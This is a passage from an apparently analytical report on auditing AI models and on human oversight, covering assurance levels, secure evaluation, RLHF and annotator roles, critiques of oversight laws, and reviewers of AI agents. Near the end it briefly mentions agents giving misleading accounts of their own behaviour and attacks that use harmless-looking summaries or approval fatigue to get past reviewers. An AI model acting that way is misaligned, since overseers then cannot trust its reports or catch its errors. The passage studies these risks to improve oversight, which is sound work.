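Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels apply to developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

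| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
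| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

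The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

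Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year, but called AAL-4 infeasible then. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain. Even AAL-1 typically takes a few weeks, so SecureBio's four days would fall short.

The levels don't cover a benefits office that merely uses a model. A local auditor could still borrow the idea and state which of the office's claims they had checked and which they had taken on trust.

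### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that even output probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, and an honest evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how between them. Public bodies also have secrets to protect. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with an agency that must keep its scoring rubric from applicants so they can't game it.

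Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can supervise access. Auditors could run tests on the model's internals through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's premises. Confidentiality agreements and professional rules could deter leaks, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They admit nobody has yet worked out how to design an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

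Supervision is a problem if it lets the developer see the tests, because the developer can then prepare the model for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises several proposals for secure access on this ground, including one that requires the model's owner to read and approve all the audit code.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts while protecting both the model's owner and the evaluator. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts data in memory. In the paper's method, each side first checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software to confirm what it will run. The owner then uploads the model's weights and the evaluator uploads the prompts. The evaluator receives aggregate results,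 and neither side sees the other's material.

The cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would normally have to collude to break this protection. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied heavily on the chip manufacturers. The pilot also used only benchmark prompts, so it did not show whether the method would work for auditors who need to examine a model's internals.

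On-site evaluation has become more realistic. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) described it as the preferred format but not yet feasible. In 2026 OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators work in its offices, and Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access similar to that of employees. NPR points out that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. These arrangements suggest that developers can manage the security risk when they want to, although in both cases the developers chose the terms.

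Redaction can protect what remains sensitive in the report, as long as the audited company doesn't have the final say over what is redacted. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, which could include embarrassing findings as well as security details. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redaction to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

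## The case for human judgement during training

An auditor who traces the severance fault to the model will probably ask the provider to retrain it. People who guide the original training have a chance to prevent the fault for every office that uses the model.

Suppose thirty offices each use the model to draft decisions on 1,000 claims a month. When a caseworker corrects a draft, the correction helps only that claimant. If annotators teach the model how to treat severance pay, that training can affect all 30,000 monthly drafts, and the annotators' workload doesn't grow when another office starts using the model.

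Training also affects behaviour that an office can't fully control through instructions. The office might tell the model never to count severance pay as wages and find that it sometimes still does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) both deal with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that an agent's behaviour depends on its training, so instructions given at deployment can't guarantee how it will behave.

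Ratings also let people convey goals that they can't put into a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). For example, most benefits lawyers could say which of two decision letters is clearer, but few could write an equation for a clear and fair one.

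### How ratings change a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of internet text and often failed to do what users asked.

Annotators first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For the benefits model, an annotator might write the correct decision for a sample claim that includes severance pay.

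Annotators then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. This yields a lot of data, since nine ranked answers give 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The number should be higher for answers that annotators would prefer.

In the last step, the main model answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the main model to raise its scores. Because people don't have to rate these answers, a limited number of human judgements can steer a much longer period of training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier experiment with the method, at most 60,000 human-rated samples guided two million rounds of training.

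A model trained only to raise its score can produce text that scores well but reads badly. The researchers therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. When the 2019 experimenters removed this penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model wrote phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

### From a majority to a reward

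The reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to people's choices. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

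A confident tone can mislead annotators. Suppose one draft confidently but wrongly counts severance pay as wages, another treats it correctly, and annotators prefer the wrong draft 60 percent of the time. The reward learned from their choices is then higher for the wrong draft by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The last training step can magnify that gap. In theory, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model can write only these two drafts and was originally equally likely to write either. With $\beta = 1$, it writes the wrong one 60 percent of the time. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, it does so 98 percent of the time. Real training can stop well short of this optimum, as it did in the 2019 experiment, but it moves in the same direction.

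This magnification is also a large part of the method's appeal. If people choose the correct draft 60 percent of the time, the same arithmetic gives a model that is right 98 percent of the time, which makes it far more consistent than the people who trained it.

The formula does not account for why annotators disagree. All of them might have leaned slightly towards the wrong answer, or the 40 percent who knew the severance rule might have been certain it was wrong. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that a reward model built as if everyone shared a single preference can treat a minority's views as noise. For the benefits model, that minority might be the only annotators who understood the law.

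### From video clips to InstructGPT

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made learning from human ratings, which researchers had studied for years, practical for much more complex tasks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

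Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. These annotators agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group, who had neither taken the test nor produced training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had learned more than the tastes of its annotators. The original group even preferred InstructGPT's answers when the model was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

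There was also some evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar tasks. InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, even though more than 96 percent of its training data was in English. This gives some support to the argument from scale, though following a request in French is a much less demanding test than applying an exception in benefits law. Ouyang and colleagues also say that they aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and don't claim to have captured human values in general.

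### Who does the rating now

The basic method is still current. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches reward models and the Bradley-Terry model as the core of RLHF, then covers AI ratings, written principles and methods that learn from preferences more directly.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human annotator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats RLAIF as an alternative to RLHF. Its lower cost is an obvious attraction. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, compared with less than one cent for an AI rating.

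The book nevertheless predicts that AI ratings will never fully replace human ones, and its rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". Careless mistakes by a hundred annotators partly cancel out, whereas a model that gets severance pay wrong may give the same wrong rating a hundred times. Annotators can also share a misunderstanding, as in the 60 percent example.

*RLTHF* (2025) presents a method that divides the work by sending mainly the hard cases to people. In its experiments, the predictions of a reward model trained on two public datasets contradicted 25 percent of the human labels in one and 20 percent in the other. The researchers reversed those labels, and models trained on the result improved more than models trained on the originals. The reversals therefore did more good than harm overall, though some of the labels they replaced may have been correct.

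Training described as RLHF may not include any human ratings. *RLHS* (2025) followed the standard steps but used a language model in place of the human judge to collect 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The substitution can matter because people sometimes disagree with AI feedback. Casper and colleagues cite three earlier experiments in which they did so up to 10, 22 and 46 percent of the time.

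A program can check work on some tasks without a rater. It can compare a sum with the known answer or run tests on code, and developers use the results as rewards when they train models to reason. For the benefits model, a program could check that the payments add up and that the rule cited in a draft exists. Someone still has to decide what to check, and a draft could pass both checks while misapplying the rule.

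Written principles change what people contribute to training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and why. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that the reasons are meant to help Claude apply the principles to new situations. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. Anthropic researchers have also experimented with training on documents that language models wrote, including fictional stories and discussions of who Claude is.

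Here people write the standard and a model applies it. Revising one sentence of the standard can affect thousands of ratings, so whoever writes it has far more influence than an annotator who compares two answers. This also concentrates the judgement in fewer people. If forty annotators disagree about a quarter of the time, their disagreement shows up in the data, whereas the people who write a principle may settle their disagreements before any data exists.

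People still do some of the rating. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, Anthropic states that paid workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) adds feedback that users give through thumbs buttons, data from employees' use of internal models, and synthetic data. Neither document gives proportions, so an outsider can't work out how much of the guidance is human. Even the AI share depends partly on people. Casper and colleagues point out that people produced the data that the rating models learned from and control the prompts they receive.

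### What would make it oversight

When a company asks annotators which answers customers would enjoy, it is doing product design. Annotation can serve as oversight only if the annotators have a standard that protects the people affected, the competence to apply it, and some way to ensure that their objections have an effect.

The standard should be in written instructions that an auditor can read. Ouyang and colleagues gave their annotators detailed instructions. They acknowledge that annotators put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about those. A benefits agency would want to know if its provider had done the same.

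Annotators for the benefits model would also need to know benefits law. High agreement among them wouldn't show that they do, since people who have never heard of the severance rule may agree perfectly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, annotators picked the best of four summaries of online posts. They agreed with each other 46 percent of the time but with the researchers only 38 percent of the time. The sample was small, but the gap suggests that annotators can share a standard that differs from the researchers'. A better check is to mix in cases with known answers, as the data company Scale AI did for that experiment, and drop annotators who get them wrong. China's rules on generative AI already require developers to write clear annotation rules and train annotators.

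Records should show who rated which drafts, under which version of the instructions, and where annotators disagreed, so that someone can trace a fault back to the ratings behind it. The 2019 experimenters fed new ratings into training continuously, so by the time they identified a poor annotator, that person's ratings might already have shaped the reward model. They concluded that collecting ratings in batches would be better because it would leave more time for quality control.

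Finally, someone must be able to reject the model. In the same experiment, a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what annotators had rated worst. The instructions told annotators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any annotator halt a training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

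An annotator who sees two drafts at a time may not be the best person to decide on a release, so the provider could give that decision to a reviewer who sees the overall results and has no sales target. But the ratings are just another input to the product if nobody can act on the annotators' objections.

### What a developer would have to disclose

An auditor can check these conditions only if the developer discloses how it collected and used the feedback. Casper and colleagues list details that could indicate risks in a model trained with RLHF.

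| What the developer discloses | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The pretraining process and its data | Biases that were present before anyone rated an answer |
| How it selected and trained annotators | Whether they might be unrepresentative, malicious or unqualified |
| How it chose examples, and how it guarded against planted data | Whether difficult or rare cases were missing |
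| The type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores | Whether annotators could convey enough of what they knew |
| Quality checks and consistency between annotators | Whether the ratings were careful and reliable |
| How it fitted the reward model and handled disagreement | Whether it treated an informed minority as noise |
| Tests of the reward model, including attempts to break it | Whether bad answers can earn high scores |
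| Tests of the finished model, including for an ability to deceive | Whether the training produced dangerous behaviour |
| Internal and external audits, and expected failures | Which risks the developer knew about |
| Plans to monitor the model and correct failures | Whether anyone is ready to act after release |

The first five items are the most relevant to the severance fault because they can show whether annotators saw such claims and knew the rule. How developers handle disagreement among annotators also matters, since two developers could build different reward models from the same ratings.

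Public documents cover only part of this list. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports many tests of the finished model, but its passage on paid workers gives no headcount, selection criteria or agreement rate. The public summary of training content has headings for web data, user data and synthetic data, but none for annotators. OpenAI published more in 2022, when the InstructGPT paper gave the number of annotators, their screening process, their instructions and their agreement rates.

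Some of these details could help a competitor or someone who wants to misuse the model. Casper and colleagues would let developers share them privately with auditors, and they note that a developer can often describe its safety measures without revealing how to build the model. A benefits office could learn whether any annotator knew the severance rule without access to the reward model.

### Whether guidance in training counts

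The wording of Article 14 supports reserving the word "oversight" for control during use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what overseers should be able to do under the article: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or override them, and stop the system. An annotator who finished work in March can't override a letter the system produces in June. A single round of ratings before release also fails Baum and Laux's test.

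There is also a practical reason for this strictness. If ratings before release satisfied the duty, a provider could cite its annotators as proof of compliance, and an office could let the model send letters without anyone monitoring it.

Other writers use the terms more broadly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) includes people who label data among the humans in the loop, and traces this usage to machine learning, alongside older traditions in aviation and autonomous weapons. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) associates human agency and oversight with the whole life of a system, though it acknowledges that people commonly understand oversight as active supervision. Christiano and colleagues called their rater a "human overseer" in 2017. These uses don't determine what a statute requires, because legislators can use a word differently from engineers.

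A stronger reply relies on Article 14's demand for effective oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that people who only react to what an agent does face structural limits. It proposes that they also oversee the agent when they specify its task and when they inspect its work. If reaction alone isn't effective, Article 14 would require providers to design their systems for this earlier involvement too. The argument depends on that premise, and it suits fast-moving agents better than a drafting tool whose output can wait for a caseworker to review it. Extending the argument from specifying an agent's task to rating sample answers also requires a further step.

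The reply gives legislators a good reason to regulate training, but annotators are still no substitute for someone who can stop the system. Continuing feedback on drafts from real use comes closer, especially if a reviewer can withdraw the model until the provider has retrained it. Even then, the reviewer lacks information that only the caseworker has, such as what a claimant said on the phone.

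## The case against relying on human oversight duties

A caseworker who knows what the claimant said on the phone can protect her only by noticing and correcting errors in the draft. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people can't do this reliably, and that laws based on the assumption that they can do so shield bad systems from scrutiny. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment a system makes a particular decision, so the argument concerns caseworkers, not auditors.

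### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of algorithms in government: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. The 41 documents take three approaches.

Twenty laws restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Agencies usually already have a person make the final decision in the most controversial cases, so these rules often don't apply. Where they do apply, a token approval can satisfy them. Many of these laws also let people ask for human review afterwards, but a claimant has to know about that right and may be months behind on rent before anyone reads her request.

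Fourteen policies stress that officials keep their discretion. Green objects that officials often use it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London trusted their face-recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were.

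The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term, but Green finds three recurring elements: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Judges already have the power to disagree. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

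Green wrote before chatbots came into wide use, and much of the evidence concerns risk scores and similar predictions. The legal wording has changed less than the technology. According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age*, some US bills prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, while others require a human to be the "final" decision-maker.

Some newer rules require more. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that under Malaysia's proposed right to human review, the reviewer would have to be competent and have the authority to reject the system's decision. In Vietnam, a law that took effect in March 2026 makes it illegal to obstruct or disable arrangements for human oversight of AI. Such rules could apply to an office that told caseworkers never to reject a draft. But they don't address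 Green's evidence, because a qualified reviewer with full authority can still misjudge which drafts to override.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports an audit that found 93 percent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. Human review may have spared many claimants, though the reviewed cases could have differed from the rest. Even so, a 44 percent error rate is terrible for a process that includes human review.

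Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green considers the best achievable level of oversight an open empirical question. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) similarly argues that many common assumptions about oversight are too optimistic, but that providers and deployers can take practical steps to improve it.

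### A reviewer as cover for a bad system

Green's larger objection is that the promise of human review lets agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, so there is no reason to use scores that never do. The court doubted the tool's quality, which Green thinks it should have examined directly.

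Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that a person would review.

In these cases, officials defended a tool by pointing to human discretion, but they may have kept the tool even without that defence. Michigan let MIDAS accuse people with no human reviewer, and other agencies that want to save money may do the same.

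Green doesn't want algorithms to run alone either, and instead proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify a system before using it. The agency first asks whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the system is, as Green believes of police face recognition. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. At the benefits office, a rule settles whether a payment counts as severance, so Green's scheme would let a well-tested program decide that with little human involvement. Deciding whether a claimant had good reason to quit her job takes judgement, so a person should do it, with help from the model only if research shows that the help improves decisions.

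If the agency plans to rely on human overseers, it must also show beforehand that they can do the job. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the staff who would use the system, then continued tracking of overrides after launch. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a similar test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers check whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them accurately.

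Finally, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

All this would be expensive for a small benefits office. Laboratory results may also not last, since Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores changed over time. Even good results wouldn't satisfy Green in every case, because effective oversight of an unjust system can make that system harder to oppose.

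### The moral crumple zone

An oversight duty also provides someone to blame when a system causes harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, because the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control.

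One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Plant managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, one of which set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

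In a more recent example that Green describes, Detroit police arrested a man after a false face-recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A caseworker would be in much the same position as the investigators if the office set a target of sixty drafts a day and then disciplined whoever had signed the wrongful denial.

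Elish accepts that the operators made the Three Mile Island accident worse. The cases show how the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens. Misplaced blame is also sometimes corrected. Crootof and colleagues recount that Boeing initially blamed the pilots for two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators then found that the flight-control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it.

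Legislators can also make it harder for firms to escape liability. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. It still allows arguments about comparative fault, so a provider might still claim that the caseworker should have caught the error.

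### Oversight as a way to manage liability

Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) offers an explanation of why oversight duties persist when it is hard to show that they help. The law can require a person as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as a supply chain input. Each form gives the overseer a different relationship to the organisation that controls the system, with different consequences for accountability. In the benefits example, a caseworker who signs each letter would be a final decision-maker, and a supervisor who can halt the midnight batch would be a system operator. Someone who checks drafts for an outside contractor might be a supply chain input.

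Goldenfein sees these roles as management tools that organisations use to reconcile legal compliance with efficiency and to distribute liability. For instance, the benefits office might prefer to have contractors sign the letters if that moved responsibility for wrongful denials away from its own managers.

A role that carries liability can still be useful. An engineer who signs off a bridge, for example, has a strong reason to check the drawings. A caseworker with the same incentive can act on it only if she has the time and training. Goldenfein agrees with Green that studies consistently find no improvement in system performance from human oversight, but objects that researchers try to draw general findings from highly stylised experiments and simulations.

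### Purposes besides accuracy

Crootof and colleagues argue that legislators put people in the loop for several reasons, only some of which concern accuracy. They list nine roles, which one person can combine.

| Role | What the person is there to do | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that don't suit the case | Changes a draft that counts severance pay as wages |
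| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Decides claims by hand during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explains a denial |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Listens to the claimant's account |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Answers for the letter |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that something was done, or represent human values | Lets the office show that a person took part |
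| Friction | Slow the process down | Holds back a batch of denials for a day |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keeps a post that the office could automate |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Helps someone who can't use the website |

A legislator might accept some loss of accuracy for these purposes. Oxford Business Law Blog's *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that human involvement increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate. An essay on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, argues on grounds of dignity that public bodies owe people a hearing by someone who can understand "the brutal need resulting from the loss of benefits".

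This is a good defence of a caseworker who hears the claimant and can change the result. It is a weak defence of one who approves drafts unread, since the claimant then gets neither a hearing nor a genuine reason. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that a human presence can make a decision appear more legitimate even when the explanation is inaccurate. Green makes a similar complaint. A person in the accountability role could also become a moral crumple zone.

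They therefore want legislators to specify the purpose of including a person, because otherwise nobody can tell whether adding one achieved anything. They also warn against assigning tasks by listing what people and machines each do better, because a team can combine the weaknesses of both, such as human slowness and algorithmic inflexibility. They would instead regulate the person and the machine as a single system.

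### Too fast, too often and too expert

Even with a clear role and fair liability rules, a reviewer may be unable to keep up. Suppose the benefits office replaces its drafting model with an AI agent that requests documents, recalculates payments and writes to employers, taking 40 actions per claim. With 1,000 claims a month, reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take 333 hours a month, which would require just over two full-time reviewers. Reviewing each action for five minutes would require about 21.

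*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure called oversight saturation, in which agents produce more than people can review, reviewers approve by reflex, and the problem may go unnoticed until a serious error gets through. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks might not help, particularly when an agent's actions are irreversible.

Constant requests for approval also wear down the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents, for example, tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. If developers train models on such approvals, careless review could affect the next model too. A reliable system can also make people less attentive. JOLT Digest cites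 the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned.

Expertise creates a further difficulty. An office adopts a model because it outperforms staff in some respects, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Let $e$ be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. The hit rate, $h$, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, $f$, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review improves accuracy only if

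$$h e > f(1-e)$$

Suppose, as before, that 10 percent of drafts are wrong and the caseworker corrects 40 percent of those. She does net harm if she introduces errors into more than 4.4 percent of the correct drafts. If the model's error rate falls to 1 percent and she still corrects 40 percent of the wrong drafts, that limit drops to 0.4 percent. The formula weights all mistakes equally, so an office that worries most about wrongful denials could reasonably accept more false overrides in claimants' favour.

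The office can reduce the volume by having people review only finished letters. At ten minutes each, this would take 167 hours a month, about one full-time job, and the office can hold each letter until a reviewer approves it. Actions the agent takes while preparing a letter, such as contacting an employer, would need separate limits.

There is also some evidence that users become more selective in their oversight with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often, while agents check in more as tasks become complex. These measurements don't show that users interrupt the right actions, and Anthropic was measuring the use of a product it sells.

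### AI that assists or replaces the reviewer

One proposed remedy is to let software decide when to call a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which developers set some checkpoints in advance, and an orchestrator, the software that coordinates the work, requests further review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Routine work continues without approval.

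A more radical remedy is to remove the person, much as AI ratings already replace some annotators' ratings in training. The legal scholar Orly Lobel argued for banning people from the loop where they would reduce the benefits of automation and risk error and bias. Crootof and colleagues, who cite her, knew of no such ban in 2023.

A software monitor doesn't get tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the model. If both treat severance pay as wages, the monitor won't alert the caseworker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also notes that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. An attacker could exploit a reviewer who relies on such accounts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that present harmless-looking summaries or induce approval fatigue.

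*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* therefore recommends that developers support human reviewers by building in deliberate pauses at important points, and that deployers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them maintain their own skills. These measures take time, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that the cost of oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their autonomy.

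### The empirical claims in dispute

Green's first argument depends on whether trained reviewers with enough time correct more outputs than they spoil, and on how much job design can improve that balance. Green relies on individual cases to claim that duties excuse bad systems. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare the systems adopted by similar agencies with and without an oversight duty. To test Elish's claim more widely, they would need to count how often employers and courts penalise operators for failures that managers or vendors could have prevented.

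The important figure for fast agents is the share of harmful actions that selective review misses, including those the monitoring software never flags. Researchers can't use accuracy figures to settle whether a claimant is owed a hearing by a person, but they can find out whether the caseworker listened to her and had the power to change the decision.

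## Do people catch the errors of the AI they work with?

Most experiments on people working with AI measure their joint performance. Far fewer count how many of the AI's mistakes the person catches, and these results can differ. For example, a radiologist may find more cancers with an AI tool but still overlook most of the cancers the tool misses.

### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results on different scales, the paper used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23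 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, the human-AI combination performed 0.27 worse than the better performer. In creative tasks, such as writing text, it performed 0.19 better, but that average comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A caseworker's choice to accept or reject a denial is a decision task, while rewriting the explanation in the letter is closer to a creative one.

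Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment, an AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People classified bird photographs correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the system.

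*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the finer comparisons need confirmation.

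A good model can fail to help the people who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several trials, including one by Goh and colleagues in which fifty physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from access to the model.

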